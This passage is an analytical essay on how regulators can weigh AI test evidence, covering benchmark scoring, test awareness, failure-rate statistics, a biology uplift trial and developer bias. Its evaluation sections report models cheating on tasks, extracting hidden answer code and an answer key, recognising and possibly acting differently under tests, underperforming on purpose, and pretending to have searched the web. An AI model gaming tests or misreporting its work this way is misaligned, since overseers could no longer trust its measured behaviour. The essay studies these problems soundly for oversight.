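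$$0.9\times 0.4\times 0.25 = 0.09.$$

A perfect test of the ability would raise the estimated chance of harm to patients only from 9% to 10%, so better testing of abilities alone won't persuade someone who doubts the other inferences linking test results to harm. But a 9% chance may be reason enough for stricter duties, and the calculation covers only one of the many ways a popular model could cause harm. Legislators can also make some of the inferences in advance, as the AI Act does by basing its systemic-risk label mainly on ability.

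### One model, three scores

A test score can be a very poor guide even to a model's ability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In January METR (2026) expanded its test set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, so there is little evidence for estimating the time horizons of the strongest models.

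In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, since the figure lies far outside the reliable range |

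None of these rules for scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

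If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, the scoring rule would determine whether the model was designated high-risk. Legislators could specify the rule in advance, but METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Two testers following the same rule could therefore get different figures.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator whose own measurement has failed may therefore have to rely on the developer's evidence.

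For a regulator worried about attacks on hospital computer systems, the model's cheating may matter more than its time horizon. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and much of an intruder's work is finding information that a system is meant to hide.

### Tests too weak to find the ability

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a model they know has the ability being tested and record how often they detect it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

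The regulator also needs to know how often the procedure raises an alarm about a safe model. Suppose it raises one for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\frac{1-0.1}{1-0.9}=9,$$

so a regulator who began at 50% should drop to 10%. If the procedure also raised an alarm for 85% of safe models, a clean result would divide the odds by only 1.5, and the regulator should still be at 40%. A developer that advertises its testers' 90% success rate has supplied only half of what the regulator needs.

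Kaur also warns that an expert who tries a hundred tricks, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires a different person to start from the beginning.

### Models that recognise a test

Strong elicitation may not help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model reasoned explicitly that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, while Anthropic was training Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year. The two companies used different tests, so the figures do not show whose models are more suspicious. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more often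 than earlier models.

Counting only a model's explicit remarks about being tested misses some cases. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model had recognised a test, and found them in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations.

Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, instead showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them to judge which were which. Given one record of each kind at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest in each company's line did best. These results show that a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not whether it would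 do so unprompted.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In work by Apollo and OpenAI, models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers inserted such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work in which similar interventions had at most small effects on openly available reasoning models. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. Because the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models, a regulator cannot apply a standard correction to test scores.

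Vishwarupe and colleagues show how much it could matter if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, and the law tolerates up to 10%. If recognizing the tests lowers that rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real uses and should have failed.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the damage to the evidence depends on what the regulator wants to establish. A model that carries out a dangerous task during a test can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test. A low rate of misbehaviour is much less reliable evidence. A low score on a test of ability is also much less reliable, because Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed when tested. Recognising the test can also inflate a score. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research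 benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's clean record in the traps that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often misbehaved in these traps. Astra may be better behaved or better at spotting traps, and the number of incidents alone fits either explanation. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse misbehaviour, and said that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less.

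### What a clean record can prove

Now suppose that the testers have brought out the model's full ability and that the model has no idea it is in a test. They still see a limited number of trials. If the model fails at a true rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound of about 3/n that a safety case can use is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

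$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three thousand trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A model with a rate just under that could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day if it answered 10 million requests daily.

Most published tests are smaller. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test questions, and the largest had 2,100. One popular set has 520 harmful requests, so a perfect score on it supports a failure rate below 0.57%. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect score 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time.

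A clean result can still be strong evidence about common failures. If the regulator wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a perfect score on the 520 requests divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same score divides them by only 1.3. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds of that rate compared with a rate half as high. Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging their tests for dangers that rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

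The trials must also be independent, and test questions often are not. Testers tend to write variations on a few themes, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse its neighbours. With $m$ questions in each family and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If questions come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the number of trials must be divided by 3.4. The 3,000 clean trials then count as about 880 independent ones, which support a failure rate of "under 0.34%" instead of "under 0.1%".

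### Trials that resemble real use

The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose all 3,000 test requests were in English and the model handled them perfectly, but 10% of its real users write in a language in which it fails 5% of the time. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound. As Kaur points out, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think the test requests resemble real ones.

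Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This shows that the tests do not represent ordinary users, though their designers never intended them to. The comparison does not show whether the tests resemble real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

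Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite an experiment in which minor changes in phrasing switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. They propose a test modeled on aviation, where engineers know a part's acceptable failure rate before they test it. A public authority would first set the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs to which that limit applies. The developer would then sample inputs from that range and calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system would pass only if the bound fell below the limit, and the developer would have to repeat the calculation after any significant update.

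Using the 3/n rule to set a standard of evidence requires deciding how much failure is acceptable, which neither the AI Act nor the comparable frameworks express as a number. If officials had to set a maximum failure rate, such as 0.1%, they would know that a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and they could reject a file containing 500 without arguing about its quality.

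The method is less ready than the idea. Its main calculation assumes that a system's confidence scores follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl admit that language models often violate this assumption when the input contains typing errors. They exclude malicious attacks altogether. Their example, a car's emergency braking system, is a proof of concept, and it uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If each hour counts as a trial, the 3/n rule would demand 3 billion clean ones. The cautious formula they use for the final bound would demand hundreds of millions of times more. Their approach suits a system with one job and predictable inputs, such as the hiring tool, better than a model that strangers will try to trick. (Even there, Levy and Perl say that their certificate does not cover fairness, so the authority would have to define an unfair ranking as a kind of failure.)

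### The biology trial

Researchers can test by experiment whether a model's ability helps real people. By 2025, leading models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory methods, which raised the fear that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in a physical laboratory.

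One trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

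Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help.

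People who want evidence of harm before a system is designated high-risk can use this trial to argue that high test scores overstate danger. Participants often failed to get accurate help from the models, and those who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters also predicted the results poorly, expecting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks.

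But both groups did much worse than the panel expected, so the forecasters mainly misjudged how hard the work was. They had expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, and the trial did not rule that out, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a regulator had thought such a doubling as likely as no effect at all. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time and find nothing about 95% of the time if there were nothing to find, so the regulator's belief in the doubling should fall only to

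$$\frac{0.5\times 0.64}{0.5\times 0.64+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.40.$$

The trial says still less about later models. Participants used the models of mid-2025, and GPT-5 reached them only in the last 15 days. Later models may give more accurate help, and more practised users may get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not serve as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.)

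The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is therefore also evidence against treating a high score on a written biology test as proof that a model can do so. But it is weak evidence that AI gave no help, so a regulator could still designate a model as high-risk under a rule that required only a credible risk.

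### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

The most direct way to test an evaluation is to record its predictions before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations between users and an older model and replaced the last reply with one from the new model. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

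When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, covers only disallowed content. For that content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, which is close to chance. If other companies' tests do no better, regulators should be cautious about claims that a new model is safer because it scored better on difficult prompts.

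The simulation's estimates of how often each kind of misbehaviour would happen were mostly within a factor of two to five. The worst estimate was off by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and it did so 35 times in 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 1.7. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2, partly because many rates stayed close to those of the earlier model. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate, and they reported that this prediction failed. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

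The method largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests, because it uses real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations as tests, usually because of their format, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones. Outsiders can also use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. Estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average using a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

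Simulations are still likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The study also counted bad replies rather than injuries, so it tested whether behaviour before release predicts behaviour afterwards, not whether that behaviour leads to harm. Testing the link to harm would require comparing a developer's forecasts with later incident reports. Regulators are better placed to do this than developers because they can collect reports about every company's models.

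Most of the evidence on harm itself comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real clinical interactions that found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared published safety tests of mental-health chatbots with 20,000 real conversations. It warns that simulated tests may overstate or understate safety, partly because people express distress in ways that researchers do not think to write.

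### An accurate hiring tool can still do harm

Predicting harm from test results takes fewer steps for the hiring tool, since employers will use it for the job it was tested on. The weak point is how they interpret its score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. Its predictions may be accurate, but an employer who reads a low score as a sign of laziness is making a claim the test didn't examine, and deciding to reject the applicant is a further step beyond that claim.

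Suppose older workers at a company quit sooner than others because managers gave them the worst shifts. A hiring tool trained on the company's records would correctly predict that older applicants will quit sooner, and would rank them lower. It would do well on the developer's accuracy test because it had learned the pattern that the bad shifts caused. An evaluator would find the problem only by comparing rankings across age groups and asking why the older workers had quit.

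Records collected after release are also incomplete, because an employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects good older applicants, the records won't show how well they would have done. An employer could partly address this by interviewing a random sample of low-ranked applicants without telling the interviewers how they ranked. A regulator could require a few large employers to do this before it trusted records that show no harm from any of them.

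## How far a developer's interest distorts its evidence

A developer chooses what to test, which runs to keep and how to describe them. Nobody has measured how much these choices distort AI evidence overall. The best measurements of this kind of distortion come from medicine, where companies and public bodies study similar products in similar ways and researchers usually disclose who funded a published trial.

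### Company-funded trials of drugs and devices

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) collected 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Lundh and four colleagues published it through Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

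| What the reviewers compared | Company-funded studies relative to others | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions that favoured the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms that favoured the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
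| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favour a product, the first ratio implies that about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones do. If the two groups of studies were otherwise alike, sponsorship would account for

$$1-\frac{1}{1.27}\approx 0.21,$$

or about a fifth of the favourable company results. That is a good reason to discount company studies and a poor reason to ignore them.

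The reviewers also checked whether bad methods explained the difference. Company-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients at random, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes, and they were better at keeping patients and staff from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the usual checks of study quality could not explain the bias. A company can use sound methods and still get a flattering result, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival. An AI developer could likewise run a careful test on a task it expects its model to fail.

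Some of the gap may reflect better products. Companies tend to pay for large trials only after earlier work looks promising, and nobody assigns funding at random. A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, has the same limitation. It found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by companies and 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials whose full plan was published and 84% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce.

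The effect could be larger for AI, partly because AI developers face fewer checks than drug companies do. Careless testing also helps an AI developer avoid a high-risk label by missing dangerous abilities, whereas a careless drug trial often hurts the company that paid for it by missing a real benefit.

The review also offers the least evidence on harms, the subject closest to an AI regulator's concerns. Only four papers compared results on harms, and the interval runs from a third less favourable to nearly three times as favourable.

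### Glyphosate: two agencies and two sets of evidence

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto developed. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

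The agencies had used partly different evidence. IARC's *Q&A on Glyphosate* explains that its independent experts reviewed only publicly available studies. They found limited evidence of cancer in people and sufficient evidence in animals. EFSA reviewed more studies, including unpublished ones from companies. IARC cited this difference in explaining why regulators disagreed with it, noting that many rely mainly on industry data that outsiders cannot see.

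The unpublished studies do not explain the whole disagreement, because the agencies also interpreted some of the same studies differently. EFSA (2015) considered tumours at high doses unreliable evidence, since general poisoning may cause them. IARC replied that some of the tumours were types very rare in untreated animals, and that such tumours can be important evidence even if they appear only at high doses. AI regulators face a similar choice when a dangerous ability appears only after testers remove a model's safeguards and spend heavily on trying to elicit it.

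Scientists who criticised EFSA's conclusion pointed out that two of the companies' unpublished mouse studies had reported a significant trend in kidney tumours. Publishing those studies in full would have let IARC's experts weigh these results too.

EU legislators responded to the controversy with Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. Companies must notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application, and EFSA publishes the studies it receives, apart from confidential details. If a company leaves a notified study out of its application without a valid reason, the application is invalid. In cases of serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies. These rules make it harder to hide a bad result, but in ordinary cases the company still designs the studies and pays for them.

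A company can also disguise its own evidence as someone else's. In 2000 three scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a review concluding that Monsanto's herbicide Roundup posed no health risk to people. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing" while outside scientists would "edit & sign their names". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

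The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, after two researchers complained, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Its editor cited the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers. He also objected that the review's conclusion on cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions.

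The retraction is strong evidence about who wrote the review but weak evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction. The US Environmental Protection Agency said its new assessment would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). By June 2026 a publisher was examining two more glyphosate papers, whose authors deny any ghostwriting, Retraction Watch reported in *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

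### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

AI has no equivalent of the 8,000 drug trials, but outsiders have checked a few developer claims on the same benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored under 2% (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested o3 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

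Chance cannot easily explain the gap. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290. If both sets were random samples of equally hard problems, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{180}+\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{290}}\approx 0.037,$$

so a gap of 15 percentage points is about four standard errors.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three other explanations. OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software, let it use more computing power on each problem, or tested it on an easier subset. Crouse adds that OpenAI tested a pre-release version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different set of reasoning tests, also found that the released o3 did much worse than the December version.

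Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI's announcement had disclosed two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher score, and was fairly sure that the public could not get the same performance. The company's interest therefore showed in its decision to headline the higher score. A customer should have relied on the lower one, but a regulator asking what the model could do at its best should have wanted the higher one and an explanation of how OpenAI got it.

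OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owned them and could see their solutions, except those to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Access to the answers is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but it meant outsiders could not rule that out.

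An outside tester has less reason to distort a result but can still get it wrong, and Epoch's figure had faults. Epoch tested o3 with a limit on how much text the model could process on each problem, which may have held the score down. It raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch also corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors.

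### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site ranks models by scores calculated from millions of these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few large companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

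Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

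The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score, on average, about two standard deviations, or 20 points, above their true level. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody outside Meta knows how much it gained. Some of any gain would also be real, because a company that tries 27 different versions may find a better one.

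That defence works only if the company releases the version it tested. Reports in 2025 accused Meta of publishing scores from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the public one. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

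Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Training on the requests in a known safety test could likewise improve a model's score without making it much safer elsewhere.

Many of the people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. They disclosed this interest, which is a reason to check their account of the site's policies, but the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for anyone with access to repeat.

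### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score and another of 62.7%, both from the benchmark's creators.

The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long sessions. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

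OpenAI had made its case for the second harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Turning on the two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize replied that a common, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now publishes both scores.

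Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's features and 62.7% on the standard harness. This is an honest difference of set-up, since ARC Prize itself got 99.9% when it used those features. But many news reports misleadingly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that its own coverage had done this.

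The score a regulator needs depends on the law. To compare a model with the most advanced ones, as under the AI Act's systemic-risk label, the regulator needs to test them all with the same harness. To find out whether a model can carry out a particular attack, the regulator should test it with the best harness an attacker could get.

OpenAI's choice among runs added about one point to the score, while changing the harness added 37. The company's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort, and the published version gave the 99.9% that Astra achieved at a lower setting. OpenAI disclosed that it reports the best score at any effort level.

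Other figures in the announcement are harder to judge because no outsider has reproduced them. Forlini found that Astra's reported rate of made-up answers fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication and then went back to 4.2%. Some changes made rival models look worse and others made them look better. OpenAI told her that most tests vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the technical document did not give the number of questions in the test of made-up answers. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance.

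| Case | Developer's figure | Outside figure | Most likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Mostly set-up and model version, with some bias in the choice of headline |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | One published score after 27 private versions | None for the private versions | Bias from choosing among scores, of unknown size |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 99.9% and 62.7% | Set-up |

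A developer's result may differ from independent results because of the test set-up or because the developer chose which run to report. A regulator can often separate these causes by having an outsider repeat the developer's test with the same settings. If the result holds, the gap comes from the set-up. If it doesn't, the regulator should ask how many runs the developer made and why it reported that one.

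These three cases are seriously limited as evidence about designation because the developers all wanted high scores, to impress customers. A developer contesting a high-risk label wants a low score on dangerous abilities, and there is no comparable public record of outsiders checking claims of low scores. The cases also attracted attention because the numbers were striking, so they may not be typical.

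### How much weight a regulator should give each result

A regulator can turn these concerns into a discount by asking how often a test gives a clean result when the model is in fact dangerous. Every figure in the following example is invented. Before seeing any test, the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a general-purpose model can help intruders shut down a hospital. The developer's test passes 95% of safe models, but it also passes 50% of dangerous ones, because the developer did not try very hard. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to

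$$\frac{0.2\times 0.5}{0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.95}\approx 0.12.$$

An outside test passes the same 95% of safe models and only 10% of dangerous ones. A clean result from that test lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.2\times 0.1+0.8\times 0.95}\approx 0.026.$$

Now suppose that the developer's own test finds the dangerous ability. The test catches half of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones, so the chance rises to

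$$\frac{0.2\times 0.5}{0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.05}\approx 0.71.$$

The same finding from the outside test would raise it to about 82%. A warning from the developer is therefore nearly as informative as one from the outside tester, but a clean result from the developer is much less informative.

The difference grows if the developer hides some of its results. Suppose it reruns the test whenever the model fails and ends up filing a clean result in half of those cases. Now 75% of dangerous models and 97.5% of safe ones get a clean result, so a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 16%. A reported alarm still raises it to 71%, because hiding half of the true alarms and half of the false ones leaves their ratio unchanged. Evidence against the developer's interest therefore deserves more weight. The regulator can rely on such evidence heavily but seldom sees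 it, as with the ten-second reaction time in Boeing's files on the 737 MAX.

Concealed authorship, as in the glyphosate review, can also lead a regulator to mistake the developer's clean result for an outsider's. The regulator would then put the risk at under 3% instead of 12%, and might count the same evidence twice, once in the developer's file and once as independent confirmation.

If the developer's test doesn't find the dangerous ability but the outside test then does, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 70%, assuming the tests err independently. This is because the developer's test misses half of dangerous models, while the outside test rarely raises a false alarm. A regulator that gave the two reports equal weight would badly underestimate the danger.

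The size of the discount depends on the 50% figure, which may be far too harsh. In drug research, the equivalent ratio is 1.27. If a developer's interest made a clean result on a dangerous model only 1.27 times as likely, a test that would otherwise pass 10% of dangerous models would pass 12.7%. A clean result would then lower the chance of danger to about 3%, and the regulator could almost ignore who ran the test. The drug figure is an average from a heavily regulated field, so it is probably too generous to AI developers. The positive control that Kaur recommends would replace the guess with a measured rate.

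The regulator also has to work out why the developer made a statement. OpenAI published its 99.9% figure for Astra to attract customers, so the figure was not an admission, even though it would hurt OpenAI's case if the company ever argued that the model was too weak for the systemic-risk label. A regulator should therefore check the set-up before using the figure. A dangerous result in a confidential filing is stronger evidence, since the developer gains little by exaggerating it there. Public warnings fall somewhere in between because they also serve as advertising.

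Giving adverse findings so much weight can discourage developers from looking for them. Suppose an untested model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the regulator designates only models above 50%, the untested model escapes the label, and testing can only hurt the developer. If the cutoff is 15%, the untested model gets the label, and a clean result may remove it. The developer then has a reason to test, but not to test well, because a clean result from a test that misses two thirds of dangerous models would still lower the chance to about 15%. Under the AI Act, a developer above the compute threshold is in roughly the second position, because the label applies unless the developer successfully argues against it. A developer below the threshold is closer to the first.

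## Which evidence should be admitted, and on what conditions

To avoid being misled by a developer's favorable test results, a regulator can give them little weight or refuse to consider them unless the developer ran and recorded the test properly. The second approach is a rule of admissibility, and legal systems differ greatly in how much they use such rules.

### Screening in American courts

Federal judges in the United States screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys born with malformed limbs blamed a morning-sickness drug their mothers had taken. They offered eight experts, who relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and new analyses of old data. The lower courts excluded the experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods.

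In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court replaced general acceptance with a broader test of reliability. The judge should ask, among other things, whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, and whether any standards govern its use. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the court excluded the experts again. None of them had studied the question before the lawsuit, and the court held that research done for a lawsuit needs other objective support before a jury may hear it. A test that an AI developer runs only to contest a high-risk label is much like research done for a lawsuit.

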